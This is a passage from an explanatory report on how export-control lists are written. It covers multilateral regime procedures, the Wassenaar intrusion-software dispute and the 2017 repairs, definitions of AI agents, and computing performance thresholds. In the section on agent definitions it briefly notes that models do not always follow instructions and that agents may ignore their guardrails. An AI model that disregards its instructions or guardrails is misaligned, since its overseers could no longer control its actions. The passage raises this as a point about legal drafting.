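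Specialists cannot easily advise from home because members keep the working groups' reports confidential, under the marking "Wassenaar Restricted". An official can still ask a company how many of its lasers exceed a certain power without showing it the draft, but the answer may be less useful if the specialist cannot see how the draft uses that number.

A specialist can realistically contribute at four points:

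- In the autumn and winter, when governments decide what to propose, a specialist can still influence the whole form, including whether anyone submits it.
- Between circulation and the first meeting, each government has to take a position on dozens of foreign proposals, and officials need to know what these would do to companies at home.
- During the summer talks, negotiators need product data and test results to compare possible thresholds.
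- After the plenary, specialists can comment on the national rule. By then the agreed wording is almost fixed, but a government can still decide which destinations need a licence and what exceptions to allow.

### From the plenary to national law

The plenary, made up of representatives of all the member states, is the arrangement's governing body. It normally meets once a year, usually in December, according to NTI. Once it approves a text, some countries can apply it at once because their law refers to the Wassenaar lists. Others need up to a year to translate the text and fit it into their own lists.

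The munitions list takes especially long to enter French law. After the December plenary, the EU updates its common military list, in 24 languages, in the first half of the next year. This version does not bind the member states, but a directive in the second half of that year requires them to act. France then changes its decree in the first quarter of the following year, more than a year after the plenary and about two years after the original proposal.

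Dual-use items move faster because the EU combines the lists from all four regimes in one regulation that applies directly. The European Commission published its update for the 2025 decisions in September 2026, about nine months after the plenary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

### Missile, chemical and nuclear lists

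The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime handle from a few to a dozen proposals a year. The regime has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry distributes them. Technical experts meet alongside the autumn plenary. They may also meet between plenaries if a member offers to host, but only to discuss unfinished business and proposals submitted at least six weeks ahead. The chair asks each member whether it supports the proposal, has a reservation or needs more time to study it. Members cannot reintroduce a proposal that fails to win consensus after two years of discussion.

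The missile experts also hold general technical discussions, which Wassenaar's Experts Group rarely does. These discussions suit a specialist who expects a development but has no text to propose. In 2022 researchers from SIPRI presented their work on the commercial space industry at a side event during the plenary. Brockmann reports that members changed little on the list that year beyond editorial corrections and clarifications.

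The Australia Group is even less formal. In 2014 it had no standard proposal process and no permanent technical sub-groups, though it could set up temporary panels on subjects such as synthetic biology. The Australian government circulates proposals, which number from zero to about a dozen a year. Members usually wait until the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists have changed, but they can go ahead if that treaty's members are deadlocked. National delegations sometimes include people from industry, and outsiders can address the plenary as guest speakers. In 2022, one speaker discussed the risk that AI drug-discovery tools could help people design toxic chemicals.

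Evans gives the example of a government that wants to control micro-reactors, very small vessels for chemical reactions. If its officials talk to another government first, they may learn about the equipment's technical features, the size of its market and how chemical plants use it. They can then rewrite their proposal before other members take positions on it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, did most of its work in one large review. Its main list had hardly changed since the 1970s, and its dual-use list had hardly changed since the 1990s. In 2009 members of a technical working group pointed out that some control parameters were no longer relevant, and the review began the next year. Governments submitted about 120 proposals and approved 54 of them by June 2013. The review took nine official sessions of about a week each, plus informal meetings and discussions on a secure website.

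For the review, the working group introduced a form that, unlike the Wassenaar form, required the sponsor to describe the item's non-nuclear uses and say how the change would affect ordinary trade. Sponsors also had to support their reasons with scientific evidence from outside their own government, which gave published research a formal role in the procedure. Even so, members removed very few items. They wanted lists without gaps and thought licensing officers could deal with the economic effects case by case. That probably made agreement easier, but it put the burden of broad definitions on exporters, who had to apply for licences.

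### The American stage under section 1758

A country can also write its own entry before taking it to a regime. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act sets out how the United States should do this for emerging and foundational technologies that existing lists do not cover. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with other agencies where appropriate, must run a continuing process to identify these technologies.

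The agencies draw on public information, intelligence, the government's reviews of foreign investments and the work of the Commerce Department's advisory committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. The law also requires public notice and comment. Commerce then sets the controls, and at a minimum it must require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo.

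The secretary of state must also propose the technology to the relevant regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, the agency in charge can decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral American control. Congress evidently expected unilateral controls to lead to multilateral ones.

In its first request for comments, in November 2018, BIS named fourteen broad categories, including biotechnology, AI and quantum technology, and asked how to define and identify the technologies within them. Precise definitions took much longer. In 2022 BIS stopped labelling each technology as either emerging or foundational, because sorting them caused delay.

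Controls have since moved both from American proposals to international lists and from international lists into American law. BIS proposed a rule on four marine toxins in May 2022, and the Australia Group added four marine toxins to its list that July. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* describes a rule that brought Wassenaar decisions of December 2021 into American law. It covered two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond, as well as design software for an advanced kind of transistor and a combustion technology for engines. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so the public had not commented on the text before publication, though it had commented on broad categories in 2018.

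The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act without the regimes, as it did with the chip rule of November 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lets the secretary of commerce add countries to the licence requirement after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. A comparable change to a Wassenaar list would need 42 governments to agree.

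### China's draft list of October 2026

China is not a Wassenaar member and can set its own export controls without other countries' agreement. It has often argued at the United Nations that export controls infringe on developing countries' right to benefit from science and technology. Since 2020, however, it has also strengthened its own controls and used them to retaliate against other governments, mainly the United States, according to SIPRI.

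On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

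The commerce ministry is in charge of the list, but it is unclear which companies or researchers it consulted. The treatment of open-source models suggests that the drafters knew, or were told, how Chinese AI companies reach foreign users. Exporters could see a draft before the final list, as with an American proposed rule. But the draft had practical effects straight away because, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters already had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

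### Vetoes and matching national controls

Wassenaar's consensus rule lets a single member block an entry that the other 41 want. Russia is a member and has been in open conflict with many of the others since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, says that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the list.

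Despite the veto, members created entries in 2022 for certain submarine motors and for supersonic flight technology, and in 2025 they updated the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites. Brockmann also warns against blaming every delay on the war. Proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) would probably have needed more time anyway, because it is hard to write an entry that does not soon become obsolete when the technology is young.

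Governments that wanted the blocked entries began to adopt them separately. Between February and October 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States and Japan introduced national controls on quantum technology, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. SIPRI notes that members had already proposed and discussed such items within Wassenaar. An engineer who helped with a vetoed proposal may therefore still see much of its wording become law in several countries.

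In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception that made it easier to export 24 technologies to countries with equivalent controls, though not every country qualified for each technology. By then Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced such controls. The exception works rather like a small control regime with no meetings, which countries join by matching the American controls.

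Goods move freely between EU member states, so an exporter could ship a machine from a state that controls it to one that does not, and then out of the EU. The European Commission has partly closed this gap by updating the common list. The September 2025 update reflected both decisions and commitments under the regimes, according to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. The September 2026 update again included additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new items included some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking.

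Outside the EU, rules can differ from country to country, and small exporters have the most trouble keeping up. Industry groups disagree about the remedy. VDMA, which represents German and European machine builders, wanted governments to adopt the proposals discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them, while two Swedish associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

Members cannot easily remove Russia, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a state and any proposal to do so would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. They could start a new regime, but many national laws rely on the Wassenaar lists. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar controls without being members, and India and Turkey, which are members, might not join a group that looked like a Western bloc.

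### The United States and Wassenaar

American officials had begun to lose interest in the arrangement before 2026. In March 2025 Kessler, who had just taken over BIS, told staff that Wassenaar was "less effective and less relevant" and that the bureau should devote fewer resources to it, according to a recording quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025). BIS had recently paused approvals for staff travel to the regimes' meetings, though Kessler said no request had been formally refused. A month earlier, he had told the Senate that diplomacy was important to effective export controls.

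Timura and Toussaint write that, as of January 2026, BIS had reduced but not ended its coordination with important allies. Later that year, Reinsch reported in a CSIS column that the United States would stay away from the meetings and ignore the decisions. The column does not quote or date the announcement, so it is weaker evidence than an official statement would be, and Reinsch does not say that the United States has left the arrangement. The chair's statement of December 2025 counts the United States among the 42 members. A US rule of January 2026 lets companies export some less sensitive drones to Wassenaar countries without a licence, according to MLex's *US eases export controls on some drones* (2026).

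Kessler argued that the American lead over China might be gone by the time all the Wassenaar members agreed to control a technology. He put the lead at 18 to 36 months, and adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, objected that American controls without parallel efforts by partners were like "damming half the river". That objection is stronger where Japanese, Dutch or German companies make a competing product than where American companies have no close rival.

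If the United States stayed away, the other members could presumably still change the list, since Expertise France describes changes as needing a unanimous vote of the countries present. American engineers would then have no delegation through which to influence wording that their foreign competitors have to follow. The lists would also diverge over time. If the United States ignores the 2025 decisions, an American maker of the decontrolled temperature sensors may still need a licence for sales that a European rival can make freely.

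Section 1758 also creates a legal difficulty, because it requires the secretary of state to propose newly identified technologies to the relevant regime, which for many of them is Wassenaar. A government can submit a proposal without attending, but it would have nobody at the June meeting to answer questions or in the summer talks to negotiate the numbers.

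## How to define what a rule covers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added hacking tools to the dual-use list under a new term, "intrusion software". They rewrote the entry four years later, and the United States did not apply it until March 2022. Most of the dispute concerned a few words, and much of it took place in public, so readers can trace how the entry came to cover work that its drafters had meant to exclude.

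### Spyware sales and two proposals

The Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, exposed how authoritarian governments used commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes the campaign that followed. Human rights groups sued a French company for supplying Libya with equipment that activists said had enabled torture. In Britain, campaigners pressed the government to use its existing export powers.

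Campaigners especially hoped that new controls would affect FinFisher, from the British firm Gamma International, and a rival product from Italy's Hacking Team. Silicon UK reported that both firms' code had turned up in countries with poor human rights records. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, FinFisher's parent company told secret police agencies that the product secretly installed spyware by exploiting weak software update procedures.

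The human-rights case for controlling exports of surveillance systems was strong. Police and intelligence agencies almost everywhere use these systems, but in countries without effective laws the harm can extend from lost privacy to arbitrary arrest and torture, as SIPRI notes. Before 2011, the Wassenaar list covered several of them only indirectly, through its controls on cryptography. A spyware maker might therefore need an export licence because its product used encryption, which has little to do with who would be spied on.

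Britain and France made separate proposals for controlling exports of surveillance technology, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. The British proposal concerned "Advanced Persistent Threat Software". Security specialists use "advanced persistent threat" to mean a skilled attacker, often a state, who stays hidden in a network for months. A licensing officer cannot tell from a program how persistent its user will be. The members of the agreement instead chose a definition based on what the software does.

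### The 2013 definition, phrase by phrase

The definition has an opening condition about purpose and a second condition about function. A program has to meet both, but each offers alternatives.

| Words in the definition | What they mean | Where they cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| "specially designed or modified" | The maker built or changed the software for the purpose that follows | Purpose may be plain from a sales brochure but not from the code |
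| "avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" | Hide from antivirus programs, firewalls and similar products | Security companies disguise their test environments so that malware does not notice them |
| "defeat 'protective countermeasures'" | Get past built-in defences, such as running a program in isolation or randomising its place in memory | A researcher often has to defeat a defence to prove that it has a hole |
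| "extraction of data or information" | Copy files or messages; changing data also counts | Forensic investigators do this too |
| "modification of the standard execution path" | Make a running program follow an outsider's instructions | Some ordinary tools that keep old programs working on new systems do this |

An exclusion note exempts debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. It also exempts copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track or recover their equipment.

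Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, argue that the two functions cover large parts of the security industry, even firewalls, because firewalls extract data from networks. That goes too far, because an ordinary firewall fails the opening condition: it neither hides from monitoring tools nor defeats defences. They are more convincing when they argue that the definition can miss attacks that exploit a mistake in a program's logic. Many of these attacks need no instructions from outside, so they qualify only if they take or change data and also meet the opening condition.

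The entry does not control intrusion software itself. It uses the term to define three other groups of items:

- systems, equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software
- software for developing or producing those systems, and the technology to develop, produce or use them
- technology for the development of intrusion software

The drafters chose this structure on purpose. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not the spread of malware samples and exploits (code that uses a flaw), which researchers often use for legitimate purposes. Officials told Privacy International the same, according to its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. Under the entry, a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence,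 but FinFisher's maker would need one for the system that delivers and operates its spyware.

The third group undid much of this, because "technology" includes know-how, such as an explanation of how an attack gets past a defence. A researcher could therefore export an exploit without a licence but might need one to explain it. Privacy International noticed the problem early, although it supported the control.

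The drafters clearly had technical help, since they knew about memory randomisation and thought to exclude debuggers. They seem to have known less about the daily work of security researchers, who constantly send each other explanations of attacks.

The French proposal led to an entry on systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a country, which drew far fewer complaints. The entry covers a system only if it meets every condition. On a network such as a national backbone, the system must analyse the content of traffic, extract selected parts and index them. It must also be designed to search by personal identifiers, such as a name or email address, and to map people's relationships. A company can show that the entry doesn't cover its product by pointing to one missing feature, whereas under the intrusion software entry it had to show that none of several alternatives applied.

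### The American draft of 2015

On 20 May 2015, BIS published a proposed rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all licence exceptions. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2015) also made the scope look wider. BIS stated that the entry covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own or their clients' networks, and that controlled technology "includes proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". A company might have needed a licence to send an unpublished note about a flaw in its own product to its engineers abroad.

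BIS also proposed a presumption of denial for items with "zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not had a chance to fix. Many urgent bug reports concern such flaws, so the strictest licensing policy could have applied to the reports that researchers most needed to send quickly.

BIS acknowledged in the notice that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS" and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf later told Congress that more than 260 comments had arrived, "virtually all of them negative", according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. Over a hundred members of Congress wrote to the president's national security adviser. Hinck writes that security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected to both the Wassenaar wording and the American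 additions, and BIS withdrew the draft.

Most of the harm commenters described was a prediction. By the end of 2017 every other member had put the 2013 text into national law, and their security industries had not collapsed. Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues (2016), lawyers and engineers at Microsoft, wrote in *Rethinking Intrusion Software* that some governments had granted broad exemptions, often privately to a few companies, and that others hardly enforced the control. They also cited a British student who had restricted part of a dissertation on bypassing one of Microsoft's defences. Microsoft had an obvious interest in a narrower rule, but if its account is right, the text did limited damage because few governments applied it as written.

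Some opponents of the draft did not oppose the control itself. The digital rights group EFF (2015) and its partners told BIS that they understood both the technology and the human-rights concerns behind the British and French proposals. The Campaign Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports (2018), a coalition of rights and media freedom groups, still welcomed the 2013 agreement several years after the dispute.

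### Two rounds of renegotiation

Wassenaar decides by consensus, so American negotiators had agreed to the 2013 text. In January 2016 Ann Ganzer, an official responsible for conventional arms, told a House hearing that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (quoted in Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016). The administration's decision to reopen the text became public on 29 February, and Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, thanked President Obama for it on the House floor.

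The United States first tried to remove the intrusion software controls. From June 2016, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, two security specialists who did not represent any government department, attended the technical working groups with the US delegation. But in December 2016 the other members refused to narrow the language.

A year later the members agreed to three smaller changes and kept the definition of intrusion software. The specialists probably helped, since the new text deals with security routines that few diplomats would know. But their presence had not been enough in 2016, and Congress was pressing the new administration to keep trying. Asking for less may also have helped, because governments that had already adopted the 2013 entry could accept the changes without abandoning the control.

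### The words that changed

| Change in 2017 | What it freed | What it left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with" | Defensive products that merely exchange data with intrusion software | Consoles that direct spyware, and many penetration-testing tools |
| A note excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls | Explanations sent to people responsible for fixing a flaw or an attack | Explanations sold to a broker, and controlled software |
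| A note excluded software limited to authorised updates | Ordinary automatic updaters | Updaters that install intrusion software or the tools that control it |

"Communication with" was the loosest phrase in the old entry. A defender's program may have to exchange messages with malware to study it or shut it down. "Command and control" is the security industry's term for directing software on a compromised machine, and it describes what a spyware operator does much more closely.

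The vulnerability disclosure note defines disclosure as identifying or reporting a flaw to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. A researcher who sends a German software company details of a flaw in its product is therefore exempt, but one who sells the same details to a foreign intelligence agency for an attack is not. The text is less helpful to a researcher who wants a colleague abroad to check the work before telling the maker, unless the colleague has some responsibility for the repair. The definition of incident response also depends on who receives the information.

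Moussouris argued in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the old text could have delayed the response to attacks such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks, because defenders in different countries share technical analysis during an attack. The note solves that problem for analysis, but it applies only to technology, so a defender who also sends a controlled program still needs a licence or an exception.

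A further note preserved governments' right to check compliance. This matters because the exemptions depend on purpose, and an exporter could misstate its purpose. Hinck doubted that the changes answered the complaint that the definition was too broad, as it still covered legitimate security tools used for purposes outside the exemptions.

### The American rule of 2021

In October 2021, BIS issued an interim final rule that adopted the 2017 Wassenaar text. The rule's stated purpose was to ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices" (*Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021). It took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*).

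The main American addition was a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The 2015 draft would have required a licence for exports to almost every destination, but the Federal Register (2021) text let companies export to most destinations without one. The exception did not cover exports to government users in countries of concern, with narrow exemptions for some work with Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. It also excluded exports to private buyers in China, Russia and some other countries, unless the buyer was, for example, a bank, insurer, hospital or American subsidiary, or the export was for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters could not use the exception if they knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would break into a system without the owner's permission.

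BIS expected 170 extra licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, and estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520. This figure is not very informative because BIS had no export data for the new entries. It started from all American telecom, computer and information service exports and assumed a tiny share of shipments would need a licence. It also left out the time companies would spend deciding whether they needed to apply. BIS revised the exception in May 2022 after more comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2022).

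### The catch-and-miss test

A drafter can look for these problems before publishing anything:

1. List things the rule should catch and things it should miss. Use real products, messages and transactions, and ask the people who handle them to add to both lists.
2. Take each one through the text, phrase by phrase, and note which words decide the result. Read them as a cautious company lawyer would.
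3. Where the result is wrong, replace the deciding word with a narrower term or add an exclusion note.
4. Run both lists again, because a repair that frees a researcher may also free a spyware company.

Microsoft's 2016 paper would have made a good start on the second list. Goodwin and colleagues covered penetration testing, malware analysis, forensics, bug competitions and other work, and named software for most of them. They included sandboxes that hide from malware so that it will reveal its behaviour. Malware that checks what else is running is arguably a "monitoring tool" too, so a sandbox designed to hide from it could meet part of a definition written for spyware.

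Four examples show how the test would have worked on the 2013 entry.

| Example | Should the rule catch it? | 2013 text | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that infects phones and reads their messages | Yes | Caught by "operation or delivery" | None needed | Still caught |
| A penetration-testing tool for a bank | No, if the bank consents | Often caught by the same words | A licence exception based on user and purpose | Listed, but usually exportable without a licence |
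| A bug report to a software company abroad | No | Caught by the technology control | Exclusion note on vulnerability disclosure | Free |
| An automatic updater for an office program | No | Doubtful | Exclusion note on authorised updates | Free |

A commercial spyware program hides from antivirus software on the victim's phone and copies messages, so it is intrusion software. The entry controls the system that delivers the program to the phone and sends it commands, but not the program itself. Replacing "operation" with "command and control" keeps that system on the list.

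Many penetration-testing tools, like spyware, deliver attack code and direct it once it is running. Unlike with spyware, the network's owner has agreed to the attack. Because that consent is not a property of the code, no narrower technical term can reliably separate the two. The American rule deals with this in licensing, where an officer or exporter can ask who the buyer is and who has given permission.

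A bug report explains how to exploit a flaw, so it contains technology for developing intrusion software. An exclusion for "research" would exempt it, but spyware companies do research too. Under the 2017 note, the exemption depends instead on whether the recipient is responsible for repairing the flaw, which an exporter can usually determine and an official can check.

The objection about software updaters was weaker, because ordinary updaters do not hide from antivirus software and are not designed to deliver intrusion software. Just Security nevertheless raised the concern that the text did not clearly exclude them. Spyware sellers had exploited the way updates work, so a note excluding all "software updates" would have helped them. The members therefore excluded updaters only if the owner or administrator authorises the update and the updated program is not intrusion software or a tool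 that controls it. A fake update that installs spyware fails both conditions.

### Writing an exclusion note

The original 2013 note named types of product, such as debuggers. Exporters can apply such a note easily, but it does not help those whose tools are not listed, and it needs updating as new tools appear. Goodwin and colleagues warned that a list of exceptions would soon become unmanageable. The later notes describe an activity and its conditions, so they can cover tools that do not exist yet, but exporters have to keep evidence of the purpose and the recipient.

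Microsoft wanted to replace the whole definition with "intrusion delivery platforms". This would have covered software only if it exploited a process to gain access, evaded defences or analysis, and allowed unauthorised access or destruction. Requiring all three was an improvement on the 2013 alternatives.

The proposed exceptions, however, would have failed the catch-and-miss test. One exempted sales under $1 million, which would have let small spyware contracts through and encouraged sellers to split large ones. Another covered capabilities for "adding to or modifying the security or functionality of systems". Spyware modifies a phone's functionality, and this exception, unlike the next one, did not mention the owner's consent. The list also exempted "network-capable devices including mobile devices and smart meters". The Wassenaar definition uses almost the same words to describe the devices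 the control protects, so this was probably a copying mistake. The members did not adopt the proposal. Its faults suggest that specialists should also run the test on their own drafts, preferably with someone who wants the rule to be strict.

### Eleven definitions of AI agents

Drafters now face a similar task with AI agents, programs in which an AI model takes a series of actions, such as searching databases or sending email, without a person approving each one. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap: How the Technical Mechanisms of Agentic AI Outpace Global Legal Frameworks*, examined eleven definitions and compared them with material from six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They conclude that officials keep making four mistakes:

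- They describe software in terms of human thought, with verbs such as "reason" and "decide".
- They treat an agent as a group of cooperating programs, although one model with tools can act alone.
- They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, when it comes from a loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and continues.
- They say that agents learn, when the model usually stays fixed and the program only adds stored text to its input.

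The catch-and-miss test supports the second criticism. The European Commission's report on agentic AI defines it as a multi-agent system. That definition would miss a single model that can change a company's customer database, and would catch several models that only exchange messages. A legislator who copied the wording would create a legal loophole, though the report itself is not a law and exempts nobody from a legal duty.

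The paper attributes these mistakes mainly to the absence of computer scientists and engineers at the drafting stage, but its sample of eleven texts can show only that certain phrases recur, not why. The paper gives no evidence about who drafted any of the texts, and one comes from NIST, the American standards institute, which employs many scientists and engineers. The sample has no comparison group of definitions that engineers helped write. It also mixes the EU's AI Act with guidance, an academic working paper and a bank's press release, and by the paper's own account several of the texts do not define AI agents at all.

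The developers' own language also weakens the explanation. Google Cloud describes agentic systems as able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks", and Osmond and Jego concede that officials absorb such vocabulary from companies. They criticise the government of New South Wales for saying that agents "perceive" and "plan", but their own proposed definition, drawn from the developers' material, refers to "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

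Some of the paper's technical claims are open to dispute. A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, but that does not settle whether the result counts as reasoning or planning. A system with a fixed model can still behave differently after storing notes for months, which may be a good reason to test it again. Autonomy can also vary by degree, as the paper implies when it calls some systems "highly agentic". One agent may need approval for every purchase, and another only for purchases above $1,000.

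The paper's claim that instructions and permissions strictly limit an agent's behaviour is its most doubtful, because models do not always follow instructions. The paper concedes this elsewhere when it argues that a model's reasoning about treaties is no substitute for hard limits on its access. Permissions limit behaviour more firmly, but only if the developer has set them correctly.

The proposed definition also has a drafting fault. It requires an agent to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, it excludes any agent that ignores its guardrails, so a rule that used it would not cover the systems that most concern regulators. A drafter could move that phrase into the developer's duties and define an agent as a system that can call tools that change something outside the program, use the results to choose its next action, and continue without approval for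 each step. That definition would cover the model with access to the customer database, but it would also cover a phone assistant that finds a free hour in its owner's calendar and books a haircut, so the rule would still need an exclusion note or a threshold.

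## How to choose a technical threshold

If a rule covers fast computers or powerful AI models, an exporter needs to know how fast or how powerful. Drafters therefore choose a control parameter and then a threshold. The parameter usually matters more, because an agency can fix a bad threshold by changing one number, while a parameter that measures the wrong thing gives bad results at any threshold.

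A good parameter reflects how dangerous a product is, so products above the threshold are more useful to a hostile army than those below it. Sellers can measure it before a sale, and officials can check the result. With a good parameter, makers cannot get a product below the threshold without also making it less dangerous, and ordinary products do not reach the threshold within a year or two.

A threshold that satisfies all of these criteria at once is difficult to find. The surest way to learn whether a computer can simulate a nuclear explosion is to run the simulation on it, but no exporter has the program. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual for computer exporters, instead requires a rating that is easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number for each computer. These requirements favour theoretical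 peak speed over tests of real performance, even though better software can double an application's speed on the same machine.

### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 to 2006, exporters rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula existed only for export control, and computer makers found it hard to use because they had to count operations on short numbers as well as long ones, then combine the processors' ratings under complicated rules. Some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts could disagree about the score.

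The formula also ranked computers wrongly. Cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions, which work on short numbers. According to BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these instructions could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and matter more for national security work, were ranked too low by comparison.

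Ordinary computers kept reaching the export threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1996. In 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) set it at 28,000 in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). By January 2002 it was 190,000. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. According to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), a Pentagon report of February 2001 criticized controls meant for supercomputers for restricting low-end and midrange servers, and recommended controlling software instead.

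Officials chose each new threshold mainly by estimating which computers would soon be widely available. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year, so they set the threshold at 28,000. This method avoids unenforceable controls, but it doesn't measure danger. A 1998 law also required the president to report military uses to Congress. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 applications, while an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold.

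The forecasts could also be wrong, and they came from companies that wanted a higher limit. An industry coalition asked for the increase to 190,000, and its representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The president's report listed ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing such a server by May 2002. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally, though the department later insisted that its review had been thorough.

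A better forecast would not have solved the problem of clusters, which buyers could build by linking uncontrolled computers. These systems reached about 70,000 MTOPS, far above the limit of 28,000 on a single machine. The State Department took this to mean that hardware controls could no longer work. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

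### The formula that replaced it

GAO recommended in December 2000 that the Commerce Department convene experts to look for something better. Commerce did so in 2004, and the new formula took effect in April 2006. BIS's manual credits the formula to the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government members that advises the Commerce Department. The Departments of Defense and Energy tested computers and helped choose the threshold. The United States and Japan then proposed the formula to the Wassenaar members, who accepted it unanimously in December 2005.

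The new measure, "adjusted peak performance", is a weighted sum over the computer's processors:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations)

Floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point, and scientific programs usually need 64 bits for each number. Exporters give the rate in "weighted teraflops", which are trillions of operations per second multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. BIS called 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two types compared on real applications.

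An AMD Opteron processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performed two such operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion a second. Multiplying that by 0.3 gave a score of 0.00156. For a cluster joined by ordinary Ethernet cables, the exporter added up only the four processors in one box, so the score was 0.00624 however many boxes the cluster had. The Cray XT3 supercomputer joined Opterons of the same speed through Cray's own network, so the exporter had to count them all. With 1,024 processors, its score was about 1.6, more than twice the threshold of 0.75.

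Officials had stopped trying to control clusters that anyone could assemble, and now controlled special networks and vector processors, which were harder to find elsewhere. Makers could usually calculate the score from published data. Experts had suggested adding memory speed or the speed of the links between processors, but BIS said every alternative was hard to define or needed even more confidential data.

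The threshold had weaker support than the formula. BIS said 0.75 reflected the clusters China already had, which appeared on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had collected plenty of data but had not recorded how they used it to choose 0.75. Since 2002 the government had licensed 29 computers on extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to analyse every military use when computers became obsolete in three to six years. According to BIS, Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the threshold.

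The 2006 formula measured scientific computing well, but a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero. Modern AI programs work mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS removed operations on such short numbers from the formula in 2006 because they inflated the score, so the rules on AI chips needed another formula.

### The A100 and the A800

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled AI chips by their speed. A chip was on the list only if it had a total processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

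Multiplying by bit length makes the score hard to manipulate. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at one rate can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the product stays the same and a maker gains nothing by quoting a different format. For the A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, the sums are:

- 312 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 4,992
- 624 trillion operations a second × 8 bits = 4,992

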